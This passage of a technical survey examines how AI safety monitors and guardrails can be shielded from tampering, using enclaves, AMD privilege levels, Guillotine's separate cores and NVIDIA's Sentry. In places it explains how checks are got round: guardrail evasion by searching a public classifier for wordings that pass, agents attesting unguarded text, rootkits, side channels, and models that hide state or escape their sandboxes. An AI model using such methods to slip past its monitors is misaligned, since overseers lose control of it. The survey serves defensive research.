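Across all steps, a user waited about one second longer for an answer checked by Llama Guard and about five seconds longer for one checked by Loki. Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and to the network proxies inside the enclave, and consider it acceptable for chatbots that talk to people. The percentages are rough because the model and the classifier both ran on outside services whose speed varies. On ToxicChat, response times with the enclave had a spread of ±1,663 ms, twice the measured difference.

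The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small one that can run OpenClaw unprotected. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. The main reason is memory, since the enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire runtime, including a Linux kernel. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* states that the feature itself costs nothing extra, but the feature isn't available on the family of small machines used for the comparison and requires at least four virtual processors on most Intel and AMD machines. The added cost therefore comes from moving from a tiny server to an eligible one. A company that already runs its gateway on a large server would pay only for the cores and memory it sets aside.

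An attestation is valid even when the guardrail is wrong, and the guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe content (recall 0.54), and 41% of what it flagged was harmless (precision 0.59). Loki caught 81% of the false answers but rejected 39% of the correct ones.

Llama Guard 3 also misses a lot in other tests. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.30 on ToxicChat's unsafe class, while Jin and colleagues had found 0.56. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a recall of 63.4% on harmful requests and 53.6% on harmful responses over several benchmarks. Qwen3Guard, another open classifier of the same size, reached 94.9% and 83.0% in its strict setting. Its overall accuracy on requests was slightly lower than Llama Guard's, so much of the extra recall came with more false alarms, but its accuracy on responses was higher. A developer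 can put a better classifier behind the same wrapper, and the proof works the same way.

### Getting around the guardrail

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to many model providers. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper was built to send the text to OpenRouter and act on the returned verdict, but not that Llama Guard produced that verdict. OpenRouter, or the provider it chose, could have run a cheaper model or answered "safe" every time, and the user's checks would still have succeeded. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, warns more generally that protecting one component does not automatically protect the tools, memory services and channels around it.

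Jin and colleagues reply that the public code shows which outside services the wrapper calls and how. The wrapper can also use an encrypted connection and require a particular certificate, which proves that the genuine service answered. They write that the verifier must decide whether to trust that service. Their reply deals with an attacker on the network, but the service itself stays in the trusted computing base. Xie and colleagues list OpenRouter among the intermediaries their own design is meant to replace. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) studies such intermediaries in the traffic of coding agents, where a router can alter a harmless response after the provider has sent it. A router could alter a classifier's verdict in the same way. Nothing suggests that OpenRouter did so, but a user of the demonstration has to trust that it didn't.

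GPT-5.1 also ran outside the enclave, but this matters less because the wrapper checks whatever the model returns. Loki's verdicts depend on web pages that no attestation covers. Moving the classifier into a TEE would remove the need to trust its provider, though a large classifier needs more hardware than a Nitro enclave offers.

The agent is a more serious problem. The developer, who is the adversary here, loads it into the same enclave as the wrapper after the measurement. The enclave also contains an attestation server that accepts any data and returns a signed document containing the data's hash. AWS allows attestation requests only from inside an enclave, which stops the host from making them but not the agent. If the agent can run its own commands, it can submit text that never went through the guardrail and receive an attestation with the correct measurement. In the demonstration,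 the agent passes its response to the attestation server as a tool call. Jin and colleagues point out that this response came from the guarded model server and so went through the guardrail. This is guaranteed only if the agent has no other way to compose a request.

They recommend restricting what the developer loads to material that can't execute, such as prompts, and fixing every vulnerability in the wrapper. If the measured image includes a tool that runs shell commands, a prompt can still do damage by instructing the model to use it. The wrapper would have to disable such tools or catch every harmful call. Jin writes in *ClawGuard*, the company's announcement of the prototype, that the assurance holds provided that nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave. He lists stronger limits on execution as future work.

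A stricter design would follow OpenSSH and isolate the agent from the wrapper. AWS allows up to four enclaves on one machine, and they can communicate with each other only through the host. The agent and the guardrail could run in separate enclaves, with the host carrying encrypted messages between them. If only the final answers need checking, the agent can run outside the enclaves, like an untrusted inference engine. Jin and colleagues keep it inside so that the wrapper can also see the tool calls.

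Even with perfect isolation, a developer can look for harmful answers that the guardrail lets through. The guardrail has to be public so that users can check the measurement, which means the developer can run a private copy and try thousands of wordings without anyone noticing. The search need not take long with a classifier that misses nearly half of unsafe content. The developer then writes a system prompt that makes the model word its answers in the style that got through, and each answer comes with a valid proof. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers in this way.

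They respond that verifiers should accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community regards as best practice, based on benchmarks and adversarial testing. This would make the search harder, but the developer would still have unlimited attempts. Keeping the classifier's weights secret would deny the developer a private copy. Users could then confirm which weights were running, but they would have to trust someone else's account of what those weights do.

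### An enclave that only relays

Xie and colleagues make a narrower claim for their gateway, AEGIS, which addresses four things a malicious gateway can do to a coding agent. Such a gateway can rewrite a command in a tool call, replace a software package in an install command with a malicious one of similar name, make such changes only when a certain trigger appears so that test requests look clean, or collect passwords and keys from the traffic. All four attacks require the host to see plaintext. In their tests, all four succeeded against an ordinary gateway and failed against AEGIS.

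Xie and colleagues' client verifies the enclave before sending anything, which they contrast with systems that let the client verify after the exchange. The Telegram bot is one of these later-verifying systems. Its user has already sent the question and read the answer by the time of the check, and may skip it or do part of it wrong.

Their security definitions are games between the host and the system, each with its own winning condition.

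- **Confidentiality.** The host names two requests that look identical from outside in length, timing and the like. The client sends one of them, chosen by a secret coin toss *β*, and the host guesses which, *β′*. The host's advantage is *|Pr[β′ = β] − 1/2|*, so blind guessing scores zero.
- **Destination authority.** The host wins if the plaintext request reaches any address outside the approved set in the measured image.
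- **Faithful relay.** The client sends *b* and the provider returns *r*. The host wins if the provider receives some *b′ ≠ b* or the client accepts some *r′ ≠ r*.
- **Streaming integrity.** The host wins if the client accepts a response that was cut short as complete.

For each game, Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the host's chance of winning. For the faithful relay it is

*Adv(relay) ≤ Adv(execution) + Adv(client channel) + Adv(provider channel)*

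The terms on the right are the probabilities of making the enclave deviate from its program, breaking its encrypted connection to the client, and breaking its encrypted connection to the provider. If all three are negligible, so is the probability of altering a message. The proof assumes that the program in the enclave forwards every byte unchanged. To support that assumption, the team sent the relay difficult inputs, such as images, tool calls and very large requests, and compared the outputs. They have not yet had a computer verify that the code leaks nothing to the host.

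A safety monitor would need different definitions, because a gate that blocks harmful answers breaks the rule *r′ = r* whenever it replaces an answer with a refusal. The rule would have to allow refusals, and there would have to be another game, which the host wins if the client accepts an answer that the classifier rejected or never scored. Jin and colleagues want to prevent such a win, but they offer an informal argument rather than a proof.

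AEGIS also has much less code in its enclave than the system of Jin and colleagues, which holds a whole agent and two language runtimes and would be much harder to review. By a broader count than the one that gives 851 lines, AEGIS has 1,236, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway, which also chooses providers and handles payments inside its enclave. Neither figure includes the shared base image and toolkit, which also need auditing. To test whether ordinary users could review a program as small as AEGIS, its team planted ten flaws in it, one at a time. OpenAI's Codex found eight and Anthropic's Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a flaw in the clean version. This was a small pilot with known flaws, and the team doesn't treat it as proof that a review would find everything.

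AEGIS is also far faster, although both prototypes run on Nitro Enclaves. Xie and colleagues excluded the provider's delays by replacing the provider with a local server that answers instantly. A small request took a median of 5.7 ms longer through AEGIS than sent directly. The same relay running as an ordinary process added 3.7 ms, so the enclave accounted for 2.0 ms. The delay grew with request size, to 52 ms at 1 MB and 183 ms at 4 MB, because the machine has to encrypt every byte and copy it across the boundary. Opening a verified session added a one-time delay of 12 ms. With a real provider, the first token of a streamed response arrived 19.5 ms later than without AEGIS, and the gaps between tokens did not change measurably.

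Based on these figures, most of the delay in the Telegram prototype probably came from how it ran the agent and routed its traffic, and little came from the enclave itself. Attesting once per session instead of once per answer would also save most of the 98 ms.

AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model are honest. If the model itself emits a destructive command, the relay delivers it unchanged, so a service that also wants protection from the model has to add a classifier to the relay. AEGIS keeps nothing in memory between requests, so the host cannot attack it by restoring an old state. A monitor that tracks a user's behaviour over many requests would need a defence against such attacks. Adding a classifier would also make updates harder. The operator of AEGIS can change billing or scheduling without changing the measurement, but every new version of a measured classifier would change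 it, and clients would have to approve the new value before sending another request.

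## How can the monitor be separated from other software in the same confidential VM?

Both prototypes ran the protected code in its own small machine. An operator that already runs its serving stack in a confidential VM may find it simpler to keep the monitor there, next to the inference engine, but the monitor then depends on the same operating system. *Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) puts Linux at more than 31 million lines of code, with hundreds of newly discovered vulnerabilities each year. An intruder who uses one of them to take over the kernel also controls the monitor.

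*RealmEye* (2026) describes how such an attack would work in a confidential VM running a language model. The attacker gets in through a flaw in a network service or through a poisoned software package and installs a rootkit, a program that gives lasting, hidden control of the kernel. The rootkit can steal the model's weights, tamper with its results and change the kernel's table of system calls to hide this activity from ordinary tools.

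In an ordinary virtual machine, defenders can put a security monitor in the hypervisor, where a compromised guest kernel can't reach it. A confidential VM prevents this by blocking the hypervisor from accessing its memory. Defenders can restrain the kernel with software checks, but these are slow or incomplete. Ahmad and colleagues cite Virtual Ghost, which adds such checks when the kernel is compiled and makes system calls 3.9 times slower on average. AMD's processors offer a hardware boundary inside the confidential VM instead.

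### AMD's privilege levels

AMD provides four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs) inside a confidential VM, numbered from 0 (the highest) to 3. Each virtual processor, the share of a physical processor that runs the VM's software, has one level. The hardware records this level in the virtual processor's save area, the protected memory that holds its registers while it is paused. The level stays the same for as long as the save area exists, whatever software the virtual processor runs.

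Each level has its own permissions for accessing memory, which the processor stores in the same table that records where each page belongs. Asad and colleagues explain that when the VM accepts a new page, level 0 has full access and the other levels have none. Software at level 0 then grants access with the RMPADJUST instruction. Lower levels can use this instruction too, but only to set permissions for levels below their own, and they can't grant permissions they don't have. The hardware checks the permissions whenever software in the VM accesses the VM's private memory.

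VMPLs are independent of the older division between kernel mode and user mode. A kernel at level 3 still runs in kernel mode and manages its own processes, but it can't access a page that level 0 has closed to level 3. A program can also run in user mode at level 0. If a gate's sealing key is stored on a page that level 0 has closed to level 3, an intruder who controls the level 3 kernel can add that page to the kernel's memory map, but the first attempt to read it causes a fault.

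Only software at level 0 can accept memory from the hypervisor or create save areas. If a kernel at a less privileged level could create save areas, it could give itself a virtual processor at level 0. Such a kernel must therefore request both operations from the software at level 0. AMD has published a small program for this role, the Secure VM Service Module (SVSM), and several research systems build on it.

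### Veil: a security monitor above the kernel

Ahmad and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the host from the beginning. Attestation confirms that the VM started with the right software, but the attacker later breaks into its kernel through network packets or messages from the hypervisor. The team trusts AMD's processor and excludes denial of service, physical attacks and side channels (indirect leaks, for example through the time a computation takes).

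Veil combines the four levels with the two older modes:

- **Level 0, kernel mode:** VeilMon, a security monitor that controls memory permissions and virtual processors. It doesn't judge any content.
- **Level 1, kernel mode:** protected services, such as one that prevents changes to the kernel's code.
- **Level 2, user mode:** enclaves, each of which holds a sensitive program.
- **Level 3, both modes:** Linux and all ordinary programs.

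Veil runs its services at level 1 and any number of enclaves at level 2, since four levels are too few to give each service and enclave its own. Putting them all on one level would be unsafe, because Linux loads the enclaves and could load a malicious one. The enclaves run in user mode, so they can't change their own memory maps. A service at level 1 keeps those maps and checks that no two enclaves share a page. The services all run in kernel mode, where no comparable barrier separates them, so a bug in one could expose the others.

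Since a virtual processor can't change its level, the simplest design would reserve some processors for the security monitor and leave them idle most of the time. Veil instead creates several save areas for each virtual processor, one for each domain that needs to run on it. A request from Linux to VeilMon then goes as follows:

1. Linux writes the request into a buffer that both sides can access.
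2. It sends the hypervisor a message asking for a switch to VeilMon, and pauses. The hardware stores its registers in its save area.
3. The hypervisor resumes the same virtual processor from VeilMon's save area.
4. VeilMon reads the request, checks it and carries it out, then switches back in the same way.

The hypervisor can't read or change the save areas, but it can return to Linux without having run VeilMon. Asad and colleagues describe a check for this in the SVSM protocol, in which the caller sets a flag that only the SVSM clears. If the flag is still set afterwards, the call never took place.

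Linux normally starts virtual processors and accepts or releases memory pages itself, but here it must ask VeilMon to do both. VeilMon refuses any request that would affect protected memory. It also checks every memory address that Linux passes to it, because an intruder could otherwise supply an address inside VeilMon's own memory and make VeilMon overwrite itself.

The team tried two attacks from a compromised kernel, one to change VeilMon's memory maps and one to overwrite protected kernel code. Both attacks halted the VM, so a safety monitor protected in this way would fail closed.

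Ahmad and colleagues express the running cost as

*cost = cost of one switch × number of switches*

A switch took 7,135 processor cycles on the test machine, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary exit to the hypervisor. Saving and restoring the protected registers accounts for most of this. Linux rarely needs VeilMon after start-up, so programs that used no protected service slowed down by less than 2%. Starting the VM took about two seconds (13%) longer.

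Programs that used a protected service slowed down by 2% to 64%. The highest figures came from enclaves, which must leave their protected memory for every system call. Common system calls took 3.3 to 7.1 times as long, and five real programs, including a web server and two databases, ran 4.9% to 63.9% slower. A safety classifier that receives a text, computes for a while and returns a score would switch in and out of protected memory much less often than a database.

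Veil is still a prototype. VeilMon lacks the cryptography to measure enclaves and communicate securely with a remote user, so that user can't yet verify what an enclave runs. Veil also requires changes to the hypervisor, which a public cloud customer can't make.

### Enclaves, cages and checks on program files

*The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents NestedSGX, which removes both of these obstacles. It recreates Intel's SGX enclaves inside an AMD confidential VM without changes to the hypervisor. A security monitor runs in kernel mode at level 0, the enclaves run in user mode at the same level, and Linux runs at level 1. With the enclaves at level 0, a call from an ordinary program to an enclave needs only one switch of level in each direction. But only ordinary memory maps separate the enclaves from the most privileged code in the VM. For users who find this too risky,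 Wang and colleagues suggest moving the enclaves to level 1 and Linux to level 3.

NestedSGX also gives each enclave its own attestation. The security monitor generates a signing key and puts a hash of the public key into AMD's hardware-signed report. It then measures each enclave as the enclave loads and signs a second report with the signing key. A verifier who has checked the first report can therefore trust the second. An operator could use this to load a new version of a safety classifier without rebuilding the VM image, though clients would still have to approve the new measurement.

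In NestedSGX, an empty call into an enclave and back took 33,584 cycles, or 12 microseconds, about three times as long as on Intel's hardware. An earlier system, vSGX, put the enclave and the rest of the program in two separate confidential VMs, and its published time for the same call is about 1.5 milliseconds. Most of that difference comes from encrypting messages and passing them between the VMs. Computation inside NestedSGX ran less than 2% slower than without protection. Programs with heavy input and output slowed down more. The Redis database handled 15.7% fewer operations, and reading from disk ran at about 65% of normal speed.

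*Cabin* (Mei, Xia et al., 2024) reverses the arrangement by trusting the operating system and confining a suspect program to user mode at a lower privilege level. A small "proxy-kernel" there receives the program's system calls, filters them, and either handles them itself or forwards them to Linux. In an AI service, the inference engine could be the confined program, while the safety monitor ran as an ordinary process under Linux. The monitor would need no rewriting, but all of Linux would stay in the TCB. The engine could still take over the kernel if the filter let through a system call that exposed a kernel flaw.

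Cabin's overhead averaged about 5% on a set of computing benchmarks, but handling a page fault took 2.3 times as long. Its support for creating threads and processes is incomplete, so it can't yet run a typical inference engine. Cabin is also hard to combine with Veil, because Veil already runs Linux at the lowest level, leaving no level below it for Cabin to use.

The third system, Mao and Chang's *PS-UIE* (2026), addresses a gap in attestation, which covers what the VM loaded at launch but not the programs it starts later. Linux runs at level 1, with hooks added where it starts a program, loads a library, or makes existing memory executable. Each hook sends a request to a monitor at level 0. The monitor hashes the code, looks up the hash in a signed list of rules, and returns "allow" or "deny", which Linux then acts on.

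Starting a 4 KB program took 1.11 times as long with these checks, and starting a 1 MB program took 9.19 times as long, since the monitor has to hash all the code first. An inference engine that runs for weeks would have most of this delay only once, at start-up.

Mao and Chang assume the hooks faithfully send their requests. An intruder who controls the kernel can remove the hooks or ignore the answers, so PS-UIE can block unapproved programs from starting only while the kernel is uncompromised. PS-UIE also covers only program files in machine code. Much of vLLM is written in Python, and the kernel treats Python source files as data. The attack by Shi and colleagues, which replaced one function inside a running vLLM process, would therefore probably not have triggered a check.

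| System | At the highest level | At lower levels | If an intruder takes over Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil | Security monitor | Services, then enclaves, then Linux | Services and enclaves stay protected |
| NestedSGX | Security monitor and enclaves | Linux and ordinary programs | Enclaves stay protected |
| Cabin | Linux and trusted programs | Proxy-kernel and the confined program | Protection fails |
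| PS-UIE | Integrity monitor | Linux with its hooks, and all programs | The intruder can bypass new checks |

For a safety monitor that has to survive the loss of the kernel, only Veil and NestedSGX offer a suitable layout.

### Intel and Arm

Arm's CCA can divide a confidential VM into planes. According to Wang and colleagues, each plane is essentially a separate virtual machine, but all the planes in one confidential VM share the same memory addresses. Plane 0, which has the most privileges, can hold a small supervisor that controls switches between the other planes and limits which memory they can use. A safety monitor could run in plane 0 and the serving stack in another plane. Planes don't divide up a single program, and *CCX* (2026) notes that CCA has no built-in way to isolate processes from each other or separate the parts of one process.

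Intel's counterpart is TD partitioning, named after "trust domain", Intel's term for a confidential VM. It lets a privileged part of the trust domain manage virtual machines nested inside it. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) explains that the TDX module already controls how a trust domain's private memory addresses map to physical memory. Wang and colleagues expect that NestedSGX could move to Intel or Arm, but warn that developers may not be free to customise the software that enforces the isolation. Intel's processors run only TDX modules that Intel has signed, and the makers of Arm chips may impose similar limits. Neither NestedSGX nor Cabin has a tested version for either platform.

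On Arm, *Airlock* (2026) instead puts the AI agent and its supervisor in two confidential VMs of equal rank and connects them through protected virtual devices. The supervisor applies the policies and produces the audit records, so an intruder who takes over the agent's whole VM doesn't control either task.

### A gate above the inference engine

The closest published design for an AI service is Omega (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025, *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*), which hosts many agents in one confidential VM. Its security monitor runs at level 0. At level 1, a policy engine checks the agents' tool calls and their messages to each other, and a logger records them. The agents and the language model run at level 2 without direct access to the network or disk.

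The prototype doesn't yet include these levels, so no experiment has shown whether the isolation holds. The team separately measured a round trip between levels at 24,465 cycles, or about 0.01 milliseconds. From this they estimated that the levels would add 0.005% to 0.03% to an agent's task time. Level 1 would contain a Linux kernel and a policy engine written in Python, which is a lot of code to trust. Omega's policies control agents' actions but don't assess the wording of the model's answers.

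Veil's method can be applied to a safety monitor that does assess answers. None of the systems above has built or tested the following layout:

- **Level 0:** a security monitor that sets memory permissions and requests attestations.
- **Level 1:** the gate and the log writer, with the sealing key.
- **Level 2, user mode:** the safety classifier and its weights.
- **Level 3:** Linux, the inference engine, and the drivers for the network and the GPU.

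The classifier has its own level because it processes text that attackers may have written and uses more code than the gate. This separation keeps a bug in the classifier from exposing the sealing key, but a compromised classifier could still approve harmful text. The classifier must be small enough to run on the CPU because Linux controls the GPU in this layout.

A response would cross the boundary as follows:

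1. **Start-up.** The hardware measures the initial image, which includes the code for levels 0 to 2. The security monitor closes the memory of these levels to Linux. The gate generates its sealing key, and level 0 obtains an attestation that contains the key's hash.
2. **Verification.** The client checks the measurement, the key and the level from which the request for the report came. All levels share one launch measurement, so an intruder in Linux could obtain a genuine report with the correct measurement and a key of their own. That report would name level 3, because the hardware doesn't let software request a report for a higher level than its own. A client that ignores the level would accept the intruder's key.
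3. **The request.** Linux receives the encrypted request, puts it in a shared buffer and asks for a switch. The gate copies the request into its own memory, decrypts it, keeps a copy of the prompt and passes the text to the engine.
4. **The candidate response.** The engine generates a response. Linux puts it in the buffer and asks for another switch.
5. **The check.** The gate copies the response into its own memory before the classifier scores it. If the classifier scored the text in the buffer, Linux could replace it from another virtual processor after the check and before the sealing. Veil's service for kernel modules avoids the same trap by loading each module itself after checking its signature.
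6. **Release.** If the classifier approves, the log writer records the verdict. The gate seals its own copy together with the client's nonce and returns the sealed bytes to Linux, which sends them.

This takes three round trips between levels: one for the request, one for the response and one between the gate and the classifier. At Omega's figure, they would add about 0.03 milliseconds, far less than the classifier's own running time. One Llama Guard 3 check took 421 milliseconds in tests by Jin and colleagues, even without an enclave. Even if the gate checked a streamed response in 500 pieces, with two round trips for each, the switches would add only about 10 milliseconds in total.

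If an intruder who has taken over Linux tries to read the sealing key, the VM halts. The gate has to check every address that Linux passes to it, as VeilMon does.

The intruder can still send unsealed text to an accomplice, because Linux controls the network connection. The levels alone don't prevent this because, as Asad and colleagues explain, pages shared with the host bypass the permission table. Hecate, a 2022 system that both *Veil* and *Airlock* discuss, comes closer. It runs an entire guest operating system under a small level 0 hypervisor that can also act as a network firewall. A gate would need a similar position between Linux and the network to stop unsealed text from leaving.

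Side channels are a concern in this layout, although the research prototypes Veil, NestedSGX, Cabin and Omega all leave them out of scope. An intruder's kernel takes turns with the gate on the same virtual processor, and the two may share caches. The intruder could time its own memory accesses to try to infer what the gate had just computed, including parts of the sealing key. Cryptographic code whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the key makes this harder. Running the gate on a processor that the engine never uses would remove the shared caches.

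## Can the monitor run on separate hardware?

Side channels remain a risk as long as the monitor shares a processor with the software it watches. The two then share caches, which hold recently used data, and branch predictors, which guess a program's next step from its earlier ones. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) points out that a hypervisor leaves traces in both that its virtual machines can find, even though the processor stops them from reading its memory directly. The paper cites the Spectre attacks, which make a processor run the wrong instructions ahead of time and then recover secrets from the traces in the cache.

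Intruders can also attack the software that separates the monitor from the software it watches. An ordinary hypervisor handles interrupts for its virtual machines, divides processor time among them and emulates their devices. These services accept input from code that may be hostile, and a bug in any of them can expose everything the hypervisor protects. A monitor with its own processor and memory needs far fewer such services and shares no caches or predictors with the software it watches.

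### Guillotine: separate cores for the model and its supervisor

Mickens and colleagues, at Harvard and Princeton, designed Guillotine for an attacker that is a deployed AI model. The model may study its surroundings to find a way to escape, so Guillotine hides as much of the supervising system from it as possible.

The processor has two kinds of core. After start-up, model cores run only the model's code, while hypervisor cores run only the supervising software. Each kind has its own caches and main memory, and no wiring leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. In the other direction, a hypervisor core has dedicated control lines and a private bus. It can pause a model core at any time and then read or change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also erase the model core's caches and predictors, in case the model has hidden information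 there to use later. A setting also prevents the model from creating new executable code or overwriting existing code while it runs.

A model core has no direct connection to the network, the disks or the GPUs. It reaches them only through ports, which are channels that the hypervisor grants one device at a time:

1. The model writes a request into a small region of memory that both kinds of core can access.
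2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can do this, so a flood of interrupts can't tie up the supervisor.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if the request is reasonable, operates the device itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

The wiring thus provides the complete mediation that other designs have to get from software and network settings. However, it may slow the model down, because the hypervisor cores would have to relay every command to the GPUs, which do most of the computation. Mickens and colleagues give no estimate of the delay. They also describe a private bus into the model cores' memory but none into the GPU's own memory, which holds most of the model's intermediate results. Separate cores do not remove every side channel either, since a model could still learn something about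 the checks by timing the replies to its requests.

Seven administrators control the system through a console. It takes five of them to loosen the restrictions on a model and three to tighten them. The supervising software can tighten restrictions on its own but cannot loosen them. The strictest settings physically disconnect or damage the machine's cables, or destroy the hardware. If the console and a hypervisor core lose contact, the system powers down and disconnects.

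In Guillotine, Mickens and colleagues treat the misbehaviour detector, which judges whether the model is doing something wrong, as a black box. They mention several candidates, from filters on prompts and responses to methods that inspect and alter the model's internal activations. The detector is part of the supervising software and belongs to the trusted computing base (TCB). This conflicts with their plan to keep the software simple enough for formal verification, because a classifier with billions of parameters would be far larger than the rest of it. The classifier would also process text written by the model it monitors.

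Operators can't buy Guillotine yet. It needs new processors, and the paper reports no chip, prototype or measurement. Its designers expect some parts to be simpler than today's. Model cores, for instance, wouldn't need a special mode for hypervisors or a second layer of address translation. To create demand, the designers want laws that require the riskiest models to run on such hardware and that reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

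### NVIDIA's OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026, after several AI companies had reported that agents broke out of their test environments. Its separation is less radical and uses hardware NVIDIA already makes. According to NVIDIA (2026), software called OpenShell runs the agents on the host processor, while a watchdog called Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores and memory.

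OpenShell puts each agent in a sandbox and checks its outgoing requests in a supervisor outside that sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page, the supervisor can let an agent read through an interface but not write through it. It also keeps passwords and access keys away from the agent and inserts them only into approved requests. A gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes, and a "policy prover" checks whether the permissions stay within limits the operator sets. The arrangement resembles OpenSSH's and has the same weakness, since an agent that took over the host's kernel could remove the controls.

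Sentry is meant to keep working in that case. In NVIDIA's reference design, the agents run on one set of machines and call a model on another. The BlueField-4 sits on the agent machine's only path to the model (NVIDIA, 2026, *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*). An agent that escapes its sandbox still needs the model to decide its next step, and Sentry can cut that connection. A script the agent has already started would keep running, but its network traffic would also have to pass through the BlueField.

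Sentry gathers information through DOCA Tower and DOCA Argus. Tower, a proxy based on the open-source program Envoy, inspects traffic to and from the agent. Argus runs on the BlueField and reads the host's memory directly, without any software on the host. According to NVIDIA, Argus identifies the host's Linux kernel version and uses a matching memory map to find the kernel's records of running programs. It then compares program files with their expected hashes and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a program opening a command line for a remote attacker.

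Argus lets a network card observe some of what happens inside the machine, but it relies on kernel records, which a rootkit can falsify. Like PS-UIE, it would probably miss the attack on vLLM, which left the program files unchanged. A confidential VM would block most of Argus's view, because such VMs normally close their private memory to devices as well as to the host. An operator may therefore have to choose between hiding an agent's memory from the host and letting Argus inspect it.

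### Documented features and promises

The best-documented parts of Sentry, Argus and OpenShell, predate the product. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) explains how to run Argus on the previous model, the BlueField-3. It lists the information administrators can expect to receive, including new processes with their names and status, hashes of running programs and loaded libraries, and the addresses and data volumes of suspicious remote connections. OpenShell is open source, so anyone can inspect it, and NVIDIA has since donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*.

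Other statements are promises so far. NVIDIA claimed in an October 2026 press release that Sentry quarantines a straying agent "in milliseconds" and raises the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%, but gave no test conditions for either figure. The company also announced that the whole reference architecture is available, though the release's closing legal notice says that many of the products and features "remain in various stages" of development. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* found few details about what containment within milliseconds means and noted that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers.

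The figure presumably covers the time between detecting a violation and stopping the agent. A fixed rule, such as a list of forbidden addresses, can detect a violation almost instantly. A safety classifier takes longer, and unless Sentry holds the traffic until the classifier finishes, a harmful command can reach its target before the quarantine begins.

Neither NVIDIA's October press release nor HotHardware's coverage cites an independent test of Sentry. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* calls it an open question whether the system can reliably detect and prevent unwanted behaviour. It also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the machines that run the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A flaw in both could therefore defeat the separation.

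The software company Tetrate tested a related component, the Envoy proxy, on a BlueField-3 with 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. It reports that Envoy's throughput doubled when other hardware took over the encryption work from those cores. The test measured the proxy's performance, not whether Sentry catches a misbehaving agent. Such a card may also have little memory for a classifier. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would fill half of the 32 GB.

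In *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, NVIDIA concedes that infrastructure enforcement "is not infallible" and that an approved policy can be wrong. The article recommends using signs of danger, such as anomaly scores, only to reduce an agent's rights, never to extend them. Guillotine's supervising software follows a similar rule. Under such a rule, an attacker who fools the detector can't gain new permissions, though the agent keeps those it already has.

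### Comparison with a TEE

The three approaches give the monitor different information and place it under different people's control.

| | Gate in a TEE | Guillotine (design only) | Sentry on a BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor can read | Messages that the gate decrypts inside the TEE | All traffic through the ports, and the registers and memory of halted model cores | Network traffic, if it has the keys, and parts of the host's memory |
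| Who administers it | The operator supplies the code; the host can halt it but not change it | Seven administrators, who vote | The cloud provider or the owner of the data centre |
| Who can attest it | Any client that knows the expected measurement | The control console, before it loads a model; possibly regulators | NVIDIA calls the hardware attestable but names no verifier |

Encryption can keep Sentry from reading the traffic. Most internet services use TLS, in which the two ends of a connection agree on secret keys before they exchange any data, so a device between them can't read the data it carries. BlueField cards can encrypt and decrypt TLS traffic in hardware, but NVIDIA's *DOCA TLS Offload Guide* explains that software still performs the key agreement. If that software runs on the host, a monitor designed to work even if the host is compromised can't rely on it for the keys.

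Without the keys, a BlueField can still block connections by address. That would not have stopped the attack on Cowork, which used an approved address. To read the content, the proxy has to be the endpoint of the agent's encrypted connection and open a second one to the model. DOCA Tower works this way, according to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with its article. This setup requires the agent's machine to accept the proxy's certificate, and it lets anyone who controls the BlueField read every prompt and response.

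Such a proxy conflicts with the sealed responses and attested connections of a TEE. A client like the one built by Xie and colleagues would reject the proxy's key and send nothing. An operator who wants both could put the proxy on the agent's side of the network and have it check the enclave's attestation, but the agent's owner would then have to trust the proxy as well.

Some information never reaches the network card. WWT, a technology integrator that works with NVIDIA's systems, states that all Ethernet traffic between racks passes through a BlueField-4. But the GPUs within a rack exchange data over separate links. A text classifier doesn't need that data, because prompts and responses travel over the network. A probe on the model's activations would still depend on the inference engine to supply them.

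Whoever runs the data centre controls the BlueField. NVIDIA describes a version for its Vera Rubin systems in which the cloud provider programs the card through a separate management port, while the customer has no access to it even when renting the whole machine. A monitor on such a card would keep working if an intruder took over the host's operating system and hypervisor, but a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider could change its rules. A TEE would prevent that administrator from changing the rules.

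When an AI company rents its machines, the provider's control of the card can be useful because the company's own staff can't tamper with it. The company may still write the policies, however, and could make them permissive. If the company runs its own data centre, it would control both the AI service and the monitor, so users would have no more assurance than if the monitor ran in an ordinary virtual machine.

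Attestation could help them, but NVIDIA says only that the BlueField provides an "attestable execution environment", without explaining who can check it or whether the measurement covers the policies. In Guillotine's more detailed design, the control console verifies the chip and its supervising software, the hypervisor, before sending them the model. Regulators could later send their own queries over the network. Each hypervisor would also hold a certificate signed by a regulator, so that other computers can detect when they are connected to a potentially dangerous model.

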